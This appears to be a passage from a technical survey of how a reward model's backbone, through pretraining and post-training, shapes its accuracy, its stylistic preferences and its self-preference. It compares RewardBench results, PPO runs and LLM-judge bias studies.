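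They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of three Pythia sizes and four datasets. This lean was usually stronger in larger models. Left-leaning statements scored especially well on labor unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

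Style might explain the lean. For example, false statements and right-leaning statements might both use more negations, and a reward model could learn that pattern. Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model on the same data, using only runs of three tokens. It reproduced the lean for the facts that language models had written but showed no clear relation to the other results. They did not determine the source of the lean.

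If neither political content nor style explains the lean, pretraining is the obvious remaining explanation. Pythia may have learned from its training text to associate certain political claims with the way reliable sources write, and training on true and false statements would then make that association affect the reward model's scores. The lean would then come from both the backbone and the preference data. But GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have worded the left-leaning ones more persuasively. All the Pythia models also learned from essentially the same text, so the experiment doesn't compare backbones with different pretraining data.

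A preference for common words may be another trace of pretraining. After controlling for how positive or negative a word is, Christian and colleagues (2025) found that more common words scored significantly higher in five of the ten reward models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question. Pretraining teaches a model to assign common words higher probability, while a rater has no evident reason to favour them. But common words also appear more often in preference data, so this preference too could have come from later training on that data.

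The political results also complicate arguments from log-probabilities. Fulay and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that pretrained language models tend to lean right in the opinions they express and shift left after fine-tuning. If Pythia is like those models, then reward models built on it lean the opposite way from the text it produces. Researchers would then need to check separately for each preference whether a backbone's probabilities match a reward model's scores, as they do for "love" and "freedom".

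## Pretrained and post-trained checkpoints as starting points for a reward model

Two studies have trained reward models from successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, starting with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and continuing through instruction tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The backbones differ only in their post-training. In both studies, instruction tuning the backbone made the reward model pick the better answer more often. The later stages reduced this accuracy in one study and made almost no difference in the other.

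### Results on RewardBench

Ahrabian and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a small dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In the runs that include the pretrained checkpoint, they trained the reward models to predict each answer's ratings for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, rather than training on choices between answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward was a weighted sum of the predicted ratings, with weights chosen to pick the preferred answer as often as possible in a validation set.

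They tested the results on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, so guessing gets 50%. It has four categories:

- Chat contains ordinary requests where one answer is clearly better. Nearly all the reward models that learned from ratings got about 90% or more.
- Chat Hard contains worse answers that read well but miss something in the instruction.
- Safety contains dangerous requests, where a refusal should score higher, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous, where a helpful answer should.
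- Reasoning pairs correct solutions with faulty ones. About 69% of the items are code and 31% mathematics.

The benchmark's labels seem accurate. Doctoral students rechecked 50 of the items that the best reward models most often got wrong, and agreed with the labels on 98% of them.

| Backbone | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
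| Tülu 3 8B, after instruction tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct version | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Instruction tuning added 11.3 points to the average, and about four-fifths of the gain came from Chat Hard and Safety. With the pretrained backbone, the reward model did barely better than guessing on Chat Hard. For comparison, the best of the 40 chat models that Ahrabian and colleagues tried as backbones, Gemma 2 9B, beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by only 4.9 points. (The paper reports the gain from instruction tuning as 15.5% because it measures change relative to the pretrained score.)

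The two later stages of Tülu 3 lowered the score by 4 points. Ahrabian and colleagues write that these stages lowered performance in every category. Both later checkpoints did score below the instruction-tuned one in every category, but safety rose by 1.2 points between the DPO checkpoint and the final one. They also write that most of the earlier gain in reasoning was lost, but their table shows that all of it was, since the final checkpoint led to a score of 78.5, slightly below the pretrained model's 79.1. Hermes 3, another post-trained descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, did worse, at 74.0, so post-training a backbone does not reliably help a reward model recognise correct solutions.

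The drop in reasoning is odd because Tülu 3's final training stage rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, many of them mathematical. Ahrabian and colleagues note that most of the reasoning category is code, but they don't identify the cause.

They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the preference version of the same dataset, though not from the pretrained checkpoint. The average scores were 62.1 starting from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, 58.6 from the DPO checkpoint and 58.8 from the final checkpoint. The instruction-tuned checkpoint was thus the best of the three under both training methods. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, scored 6.6 points higher than instruction-tuned Tülu with Bradley-Terry training and 1 point lower with training on ratings. The Bradley-Terry runs were less stable and overfitted more, so their figures deserve less weight.

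### Results on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues trained on far more data, combining about 270,000 Tülu preference pairs with 80,000 from Skywork. Their benchmark is also harder. In five of its six categories, a reward model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether the reward model notices errors of fact, often small ones deep inside a long answer.
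- Precise instruction following (160) adds a checkable constraint to a request, such as avoiding the letter "u". Only one answer satisfies it.
- Math (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus.
- Safety (450) pairs one answer that declines a harmful request with three that comply.
- Focus (495) pairs an answer to the user's question with three that answer slightly different questions.
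- Ties (102) has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Every correct answer should beat every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

| Backbone | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
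| Tülu 3 8B, after instruction tuning | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

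Every post-trained backbone again beat its pretrained ancestor, but by a smaller margin. Instruction tuning added 3.3 points in the Tülu lineage, and the later stages added only 0.5. Meta's own post-training added 7.9 points to Llama, and Alibaba's added 5.1 to Qwen. Ties, the smallest category, accounted for about half of the gain for both Llama and Qwen because the average weights all six categories equally.

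The table also helps to explain why Qwen-based reward models do well at mathematics. Qwen leads Llama on Math by 9.9 points in the Instruct versions and by 7.1 in the pretrained versions, so most of its advantage was present before post-training. The category is small, though, and 7.1 points is only 13 questions.

Safety fell from 89.8 after instruction tuning to 86.0 after DPO, a difference of 17 prompts, and Focus fell by a similar amount. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct also did worse on safety than pretrained Qwen, by 15 prompts. However, Malik and colleagues' results with other training data do not support the conclusion that preference tuning makes a backbone worse at judging safety.

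| Preference data | Average after instruction tuning | After DPO | Final | Safety after instruction tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| Tülu | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Both | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

With either dataset alone, safety rose slightly after preference tuning. It fell only when the two were combined, so the fall isn't a general effect of preference-tuned backbones.

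The low safety score for Qwen Instruct could also depend on the training settings. When Malik and colleagues trained this backbone on the Tülu pairs, safety was 88.0 after one pass through the data and 78.4 after two. Focus rose by 12.8 points and Ties by 14.9 with the second pass, so the average barely changed. The tables show the run with the best average for each combination of backbone and data. A second pass can therefore change a published category score by more than any stage of the backbone's post-training did, with little effect on the average used to choose the run.

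### Why the studies disagree about preference tuning

Reward models built on the final checkpoint instead of the instruction-tuned one were 4 points less accurate in Ahrabian and colleagues' main comparison and 0.5 points more accurate in Malik and colleagues'. The studies differ in benchmark, amount of data, training method and search for good settings, and nobody has varied these one at a time across all the checkpoints.

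The benchmark is the best-tested explanation, because Malik and colleagues also ran 17 of their reward models on the original RewardBench. Three of these had both a Tülu backbone and the combined training data; one started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint and two from the final checkpoint.

| Backbone and training | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, one pass | 68.0 | 85.9 |
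| Final, two passes | 68.5 | 83.7 |
| Final, one pass | 64.9 | 81.6 |

On RewardBench 2, the better of the two reward models built on the final checkpoint scores slightly higher than the one built on the instruction-tuned checkpoint. On the original RewardBench, it scores 2.2 points lower, the same direction Ahrabian and colleagues found. Switching benchmarks therefore reverses the order of the two models, even though both trained on 350,000 pairs. Three reward models are too few to tell how much of the disagreement the choice of benchmark explains.

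The amount of data may matter too. In Malik and colleagues' results, starting from the final checkpoint instead of the instruction-tuned one lowered the score by 1.5 points with 80,000 pairs and by 1 point with 270,000, but raised it by 0.5 with 350,000. Together with the 4-point loss on the much smaller HelpSteer2, this looks like a trend in which more data offsets the loss from preference tuning. But the datasets differ in content as well as size, and the final Tülu checkpoint had already learned from the Tülu pairs during DPO. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone tests it by training on random subsets of one dataset from each checkpoint.

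Some of the differences could also be due to chance. In Malik and colleagues' two pairs of runs with identical settings, scores differed by about 1 point within each pair, so a gain of 0.5 is no evidence that preference tuning helps. The search for settings matters more, since a second pass added 3.9 points for the final Tülu checkpoint. Malik and colleagues did most of their early search on the instruction-tuned checkpoint, which gave it more chances to score high by luck. Ahrabian and colleagues searched ten learning rates for every backbone, which is fairer, but they report no repeat runs. Their 4-point fall is larger than the chance variation in the other study, although scores may vary more when the model is trained on so little data.

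Ahrabian and colleagues suggest a different cause, that aligning a model with human preferences slightly damages its other abilities. They did not test this, and a strong version of it is hard to square with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which went through preference tuning yet led to a better reward model on RewardBench 2 than any Tülu checkpoint did. At 70 billion parameters, the reward model built on Llama Instruct also beat the one built on instruction-tuned Tülu, by 76.1 to 72.2. Meta's recipe differs from Tülu's at every stage, so the comparison shows only that a preference-tuned backbone can still make a good reward model, not that preference tuning helped.

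The evidence that instruction tuning helps is much firmer. It raised the average score in both studies, even though they used different data, benchmarks and training methods. The gain was 11.3 points in one study and 3.3 in the other, so its size is uncertain. The smaller gain may have arisen because a large preference dataset teaches a pretrained backbone much of what instruction tuning would have taught it, but this too is untested.

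### What developers start from

Recent reward models mostly start from post-trained checkpoints, though their developers rarely present this as a finding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) builds reward models on three Llama Instruct checkpoints and four Qwen3 models, all trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. *CE-RM* (2026), whose reward model writes out criteria before it judges, chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to balance capability against the cost of the experiments. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used two small Qwen2.5 Instruct checkpoints for a reward model that scores math tutors' replies, because an earlier paper had used them.

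Papers do not always make clear whether a checkpoint is pretrained or post-trained. The tutoring paper calls its Instruct checkpoints "pretrained base models", and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses "base models" for post-trained Qwen3 checkpoints. *CRISP* (2026), on reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour, lists its backbones as Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. These are presumably post-trained, because Alibaba puts "Base" in the names of its pretrained Qwen3 checkpoints.

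Google instead adds a suffix to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. The tutoring paper also uses "Gemma-2-2B" to compare model families. If that name is exact, the paper compares post-trained Qwen with pretrained Gemma, and some of the difference between families could come from instruction tuning.

The choice of backbone still matters in the Skywork series, which was trained on about 74 times as much data as Malik and colleagues used. On RewardBench 2, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 78.2. Almost half of that gap came from precise instruction following, where the scores were 66.2 and 49.1. The two scored almost the same in mathematics, at 77.6 and 77.0, even though Qwen 2.5 had a clear lead over Llama in the smaller study. The additional data may have erased Qwen's lead in mathematics, or Qwen3 may differ from Qwen 2.5.

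The overall gap didn't appear at smaller sizes. The reward model built on Qwen3 4B scored 75.5 and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 74.7, so the 8B result doesn't show a general advantage for Llama. The series also can't show what post-training contributed, because it has no matching reward models built on the pretrained versions.

Ahrabian and colleagues and Malik and colleagues compared checkpoints from 2024, so their figures may not hold for newer backbones with longer post-training.

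### Inherited skill and inherited taste

A reward model can inherit both skill and taste from its backbone. Skill is the ability to recognise the better of two answers, and taste is a preference between two equally good ones. Benchmark accuracy mainly measures skill. The leanings towards "love" and "freedom" that Christian and colleagues traced to Gemma and Llama are tastes, since neither word is the correct answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

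An invented example shows why a gain in accuracy says little about taste. Suppose that in every pair on a benchmark, one answer is better by one unit of quality. In half of the pairs the better answer is also more polished by one unit, and in the other half it is less polished by one unit. Four reward models give different numbers of points for each property:

| Reward model | Points per unit of quality | Points per unit of polish | Benchmark accuracy | Chance of preferring the more polished of two equally good answers |
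|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 82% |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 100% | 82% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| D | 2 | −1.5 | 100% | 18% |

Model A gets half of the pairs wrong because polish outweighs quality whenever the two conflict. Model B gives quality twice as much weight as A does and gets every pair right, but it gives polish the same weight as A. Models B, C and D have the same accuracy but quite different preferences. If post-training turned a backbone that leads to A into one that leads to B, C or D, benchmark accuracy would improve by the same amount in each case. An assistant trained on the scores could still turn out very differently depending on which model produced them, because many of its answers during training will be about equally good, and the model's other preferences will then determine which ones score higher.

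Good evidence suggests that reward models inherit skill from their backbones. Across their 40 backbones, Ahrabian and colleagues found correlations of 0.8 or more between reward model accuracy and the backbone's own scores on many standard tests. A formula using two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters predicted accuracy with an average error of about 3.2%. The error fell to 1.7% when they added estimates of how familiar each backbone was with code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. These estimates are meant to reflect the pretraining data, which suggests that some of the skill comes from that data. But with only 40 backbones, part of the improvement could be overfitting.

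Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 also tend to choose better answers outside the benchmark. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the quality of their choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their average RewardBench 2 scores.

Some categories test both a reward model's ability and its preferences. In RewardBench 2's Safety category, the correct answer is always the one that refuses the request. A reward model could do well by recognizing harmful requests or by scoring refusals highly in general. Qwen Instruct's lower score could mean that it is worse at recognizing harm, or that it favors refusals less, perhaps because Alibaba trained it not to refuse harmless requests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to add harmless requests and see whether refusals still score well. The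 original RewardBench includes such requests, but the published category scores combine them with the harmful ones.

The Ties score comes closest to measuring arbitrary preferences, since it penalises large differences in reward between equally correct answers. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" as a color of the rainbow can lose points for it. Post-training raised the score by 22.3 points for Llama and 16.5 for Qwen, which might mean that reward models built on post-trained checkpoints have weaker arbitrary preferences. However, the score compares the spread among correct answers with the gap between correct and incorrect ones, so a wider gap could also raise it even if the preferences stayed the same. The score also doesn't show which correct answers a reward model prefers.

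Scores below chance are a better clue. In Ahrabian and colleagues' Bradley-Terry runs, the Chat Hard score fell from 53.9 with the instruction-tuned Tülu backbone to 41.9 after DPO and 38.6 with the final checkpoint, while the score on ordinary Chat rose from 65.4 to 78.5. A reward model that simply lacked the skill would be right about half the time on Chat Hard. One that is right 38.6% of the time must be favoring something in the wrong answers, which in this category tend to be attractive on the surface. Preference tuning may have strengthened a bias toward polished answers, which would help on Chat, where the better answer often looks better too.

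This reading is tentative because the runs were unstable. When the same checkpoints were trained on ratings instead, their Chat Hard scores also declined but never fell below 65%. Reward models built on several unrelated backbones also scored around 40% on Chat Hard with Bradley-Terry training, so the preference data or the training method could explain part of the effect.

### A test of skill and taste at each stage

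*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured skill and taste separately at each stage of post-training, though in LLM judges instead of reward models. The taste it measured was a preference for predictable writing, meaning text to which a language model gives high probability. Post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable, so it might also make the model favour predictable writing when it judges.

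The researchers studied checkpoints from two open families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral 7B. Each checkpoint wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Pretrained checkpoints can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave every judge a text that ended just before the name of the better story and compared the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token.

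The skill test paired stories with copies that had the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of these pairs. All seven checkpoints passed when the prompt referred to the "better" story. When it referred to the "more creative" story, both pretrained checkpoints passed and every post-trained one failed. The instruction-tuned Zephyr preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. Post-training can therefore damage a judge's skill under one wording and leave it intact under another, and a benchmark with a single prompt would miss this difference.

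The judges' preference for how predictable a story should be hardly changed with post-training. With length held constant and the "better" wording, the pretrained OLMo-2 judge favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points in an average pair, and the final checkpoint by about 2.8. The Zephyr judges slightly favoured the less predictable story at every stage. The same models' own writing changed much more. Measured by the other family's pretrained model, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token after post-training, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising.

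The stories came from only ten writing prompts, so the estimates are imprecise enough that the OLMo-2 judge's small lean could have doubled undetected. The stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so they may have differed in quality as well as predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate the two in a follow-up but could not, because the methods that made Zephyr's stories less predictable also made some incoherent.

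Post-training did change other preferences in the same judges, making them more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared.

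## Reward models that rank their own backbone's answers higher

A reward model might inherit a preference for its own backbone's answers. Researchers had reported such self-preference in LLM judges, but Malik and colleagues knew of no earlier test on trained reward models. They found a slight self-preference in theirs. In separate reinforcement learning runs, they also found that the choice of backbone can greatly affect the assistant trained on the reward model's scores.

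### Ranks given to the same answers

Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Because each reward model has its own scale and zero point, they converted its eight scores for each prompt to ranks, then averaged each language model's ranks over all the prompts.

An average rank still depends on how good the answers are. If a Qwen-based reward model puts Qwen's answers near the top, they may simply deserve it. The solution is to compare the ranks that different reward models give to the same answers, whose quality is the same whoever scores them. Suppose Tülu's answers get an average rank of 5.0 from Tülu-based reward models and 5.4 from the others, where 1 is best. Tülu's answers are then in the lower half for everyone, but the Tülu-based reward models still favour them by 0.4 of a place. (These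 numbers are invented.)

In the real data, each group of reward models ranked its own backbone's answers higher than the other two groups did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by preference data. Two 2026 papers make similar comparisons for prompted judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares how a model ranks its own answers with how outside judges rank them. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* reports that Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own model families, while Qwen judges did the opposite.

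The method controls for differences in answer quality, but not for differences in how accurately the reward models judge it. If Tülu has learned a false fact, its answers may repeat the error, and a reward model built on Tülu may fail to detect it. That reward model would then rank Tülu's answers higher even without a preference for Tülu's style. Repeating the comparison on answers that people have verified as equally correct would help separate these two explanations.

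### Post-training or preference data?

Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same pretraining. If reward models built on them learn from the same preference data and still rank Tülu's answers differently, the difference must come from the backbones' post-training. The comparison with Qwen can't isolate post-training because Qwen's pretraining also differs.

Some of the answers in the Tülu preference pairs come from Tülu itself. Reward models trained on those pairs favoured Tülu's answers more than those trained on Skywork did, so part of the apparent preference for the backbone's answers could have been learned from the preference data. Comparing backbones separately within each dataset controls for this direct effect, because all the reward models in a comparison were trained on the same pairs.

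It doesn't account for indirect exposure to the Tülu pairs. The DPO and final Tülu checkpoints had already learned from those pairs, so a reward model built on either one was exposed to them even if its own preference data came only from Skywork. The cleanest test would use the instruction-tuned checkpoint with Skywork data, because neither the backbone nor the reward model would have learned from the Tülu pairs. Malik and colleagues trained such reward models, but their published comparison groups the Tülu checkpoints together.

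### Reinforcement learning with related and unrelated reward models

A slight preference in rankings might not matter much in practice. To see how reward models perform in training, Malik and colleagues used 17 of them to train the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They took the prompts from the Tülu preference data and measured the policy's average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before PPO. The DPO version of Tülu scores 60.3.

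They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers from the same Tülu model, which changes no weights. The two kinds of score come from different sets of tests, so readers can compare scores within a column but not across a row.

| Backbone and preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, with Tülu pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
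| Tülu, Skywork only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct, with Tülu pairs | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tülu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The nine ordinary Tülu-based reward models trained on Tülu pairs raised the policy's score by an average of 6 points. The three Llama-based ones raised it by only 1.5 points, although they had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 models. They were also the best at choosing among 16 answers, so they could evidently recognise a good answer from Tülu.

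The gap remains when the training settings match. With only the Tülu pairs as preference data, two Tülu-based reward models led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and a Llama-based one with the same learning rate and number of passes led to 56.4. With both datasets, a Tülu-based reward model led to a score of 60.4, and two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8.

A reward model doesn't seem to need exactly the same starting checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the final Tülu checkpoint instead and led to scores of 59.8 and 59.9. Sharing only the pretrained network, as Llama Instruct does, was apparently not enough.

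The experiment is small. Only three reward models had the unrelated post-training, two of those shared the same backbone, data and settings, and every run trained the same policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would show whether related reward models are better in general or whether the Llama-based ones just work poorly for this kind of training. Malik and colleagues also avoided reward models with a different tokenizer from the policy's, which ruled out Qwen, so their runs don't test the effect of differences in pretraining.

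### Why the Llama-based reward models did badly

An inherited preference is one possible explanation. A Llama-based reward model may score answers in Llama's style higher, so part of the policy's training goes toward learning that style instead of giving better answers. A Tülu-based reward model would not create this incentive, because the policy already writes like Tülu. But the preference in the ranking test was slight compared with the large gap after training. A preference for Tülu's answers also can't by itself explain a gain of 6 points, since it would reward the policy for staying as it was.

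Or the policy may have begun to write answers that the reward model couldn't judge well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) notes that the reward model and the policy traditionally share a starting point, but that the policy then changes while the reward model stays fixed. To address this, its method feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model during training. The paper proves that this can tighten an upper bound on the reward model's error, but not that it lowers the error itself.

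The best-of-16 results limit this explanation because they show that the Llama-based reward models evaluated Tülu's answers well at the start of training. Any trouble with unfamiliar answers must have come later. Best-of-16 can't test for that because it only selects from answers the policy writes before training.

A third possibility is that the Llama-based reward models put answers in the right order but gave them scores that were too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this using the variance of the reward, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

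variance = ½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))²

Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both would pick the same answer in best-of-2 selection. In reinforcement learning, however, the push towards the higher-scoring answer is proportional to the gap in scores, so it starts out 100 times weaker with the second reward model.

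The penalty for moving away from the old policy further limits the effect of a small reward gap. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main runs, a gap of 0.01 raises the better answer's probability only from 50% to 55%, while a gap of 1 raises it to almost 100%.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the first effect. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The result also applies to the true reward that the reward model is meant to approximate, and it holds however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, which real training only approximates.

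They then tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, using the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They built five reward models from the policy's starting checkpoint, varying the share of preference data that came from the policy's answers. Between the model trained only on the policy's answers and the one trained on none of them, the variance fell from 0.630 to 0.314 and accuracy on the policy's answers fell from 66.0% to 58.7%. Because both fell, comparing these five models can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy.

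Razin and colleagues made a sixth reward model by shrinking ArmoRM's scores by a factor of 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but cut the variance to 0.111. Training with this perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In this experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, but the correlation was only 0.41 when they repeated the experiment with Pythia 1B.

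Low reward variance would fit Malik and colleagues' results, because it would make PPO work less well without harming best-of-16. It is a natural explanation for the two reward models trained only on Skywork, whose training data had no Tülu pairs. It is a less natural one for the Llama-based models, which were trained on the same Tülu answers as the Tülu-based ones. The Llama backbone might still represent the differences among those answers more weakly, but Razin and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the data and kept the backbone fixed.

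Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with unrelated reward models at a lower β of 0.0325, and the gap remained. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so lowering β this much has the same effect on it as multiplying every score by about 1.5. This makes it unlikely that a small difference in score scale caused the gap, but a large difference could still explain it. They don't report the variance of their reward models' scores on the policy's answers. Measuring it would check the scale directly and take far less compute than another PPO run.

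### Experiments with other policies

The best reward model varies with the policy. Razin and colleagues trained six policies with four public reward models, including the two by Yang and colleagues that prefer "love" and "freedom". Of those two, the Llama-based model clearly beat the Gemma-based one on two of the four Llama policies and roughly tied with it on the other two. Each won on one of the two Pythia policies. This slightly supports matching the reward model's family to the policy's, but the Llama-based reward model is also larger and more accurate, and no policy came from the Gemma family.

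A larger set of runs gives less support. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 13 reward models each, three times per combination, and measured the gain in reward with ArmoRM. Their results include several Skywork-V2 reward models, which have different backbones but the same preference data, although they weren't testing lineage.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
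|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.272 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.362 | 0.389 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| OLMo-2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, pretrained | 2.179 | 2.214 | 2.213 | 2.203 |

The column headings give the reward model's backbone. At eight billion parameters, the Qwen-based reward model did better on every policy, including both Llama ones. Among the small reward models, the Llama-based one did slightly better on the Qwen policy. In one case the reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, but the gain was no larger than with Qwen3 1.7B.

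Shang and colleagues also included a reward model that Malik and colleagues had built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and released. Its gains ranked between tenth and last among the 13 on all four policies, including the two Llama Instruct ones. It may therefore train policies poorly in general, in which case its backbone's distance from Tülu wouldn't fully explain the poor PPO results. This evidence is weak, though, because a GPT judge ranked the model anywhere from second to twelfth, depending on the policy.

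These runs don't refute Malik and colleagues' finding. Shang and colleagues rescaled the rewards in every training batch, which removes overall differences in scale and could have removed the cause of the original gap. They also used smaller policies, a different algorithm and a different measure of success, and none of their reward models had a Tülu 3 backbone. But the runs make it doubtful that sharing a model family helps in general. Some interactions between reward model and policy have no obvious connection to family. For example, a reward model built on InternLM2 gave the largest gain of all 13 on the OLMo policy and badly damaged the smaller Llama policy.

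*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write their verdict as text, also called judges. It varied the sizes of the judge and the policy and how the judge was trained, but did not compare related with unrelated model families. When judges were trained to give only a verdict, making them larger than the four-billion-parameter policy still improved the result. A developer who required the judge to have exactly the policy's starting weights would lose that benefit.

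### Choosing a reward model and an evaluator

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Their evidence supports this for Tülu, and the cost of training an eight-billion-parameter reward model is modest. But a reward model from the policy's lineage may share the policy's preferences, and training could then strengthen habits that a reward model from another lineage would score lower. More preference data may not remove these shared preferences, since Christian and colleagues still found traces of the backbone in reward models trained on very large datasets.

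An evaluator from the same model family as the reward model could miss the problem. Malik and colleagues' nine tests reduce this risk because many of their questions have answers that a program can check. The risk is greater when another reward model is used to measure how much the policy has improved. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM for this, as did Shang and colleagues. ArmoRM has a Llama backbone, which could have made the Llama-based reward models look better than they were in Razin and colleagues' study. Shang and colleagues found no Llama advantage even with this evaluator, which makes their finding more convincing.

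*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) addresses the same conflict in training an assistant for caregivers. A large Qwen3.5 judge supplied the reward for a smaller Qwen3.5 policy, which could have taught the policy to use phrases and sentence lengths that Qwen models happen to rate highly. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main evaluation and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore some of the trained policy's outputs to check whether its scores agreed with the Qwen judge's.

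Such agreement would show that the Qwen judge's scores for the finished policy aren't peculiar to Qwen, but not whether training with a DeepSeek judge would have produced a different, perhaps better, policy. Testing that would require training the same starting policy once with each judge and comparing the results using an evaluator from neither family.

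## LLM judges that favour their own answers

A prompted judge may overrate its own answers, but this self-preference is hard to measure. The judge may also choose them because they are better, or by chance when it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of three LLM judges with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that their data couldn't settle whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. They noted that a controlled test was difficult because it would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

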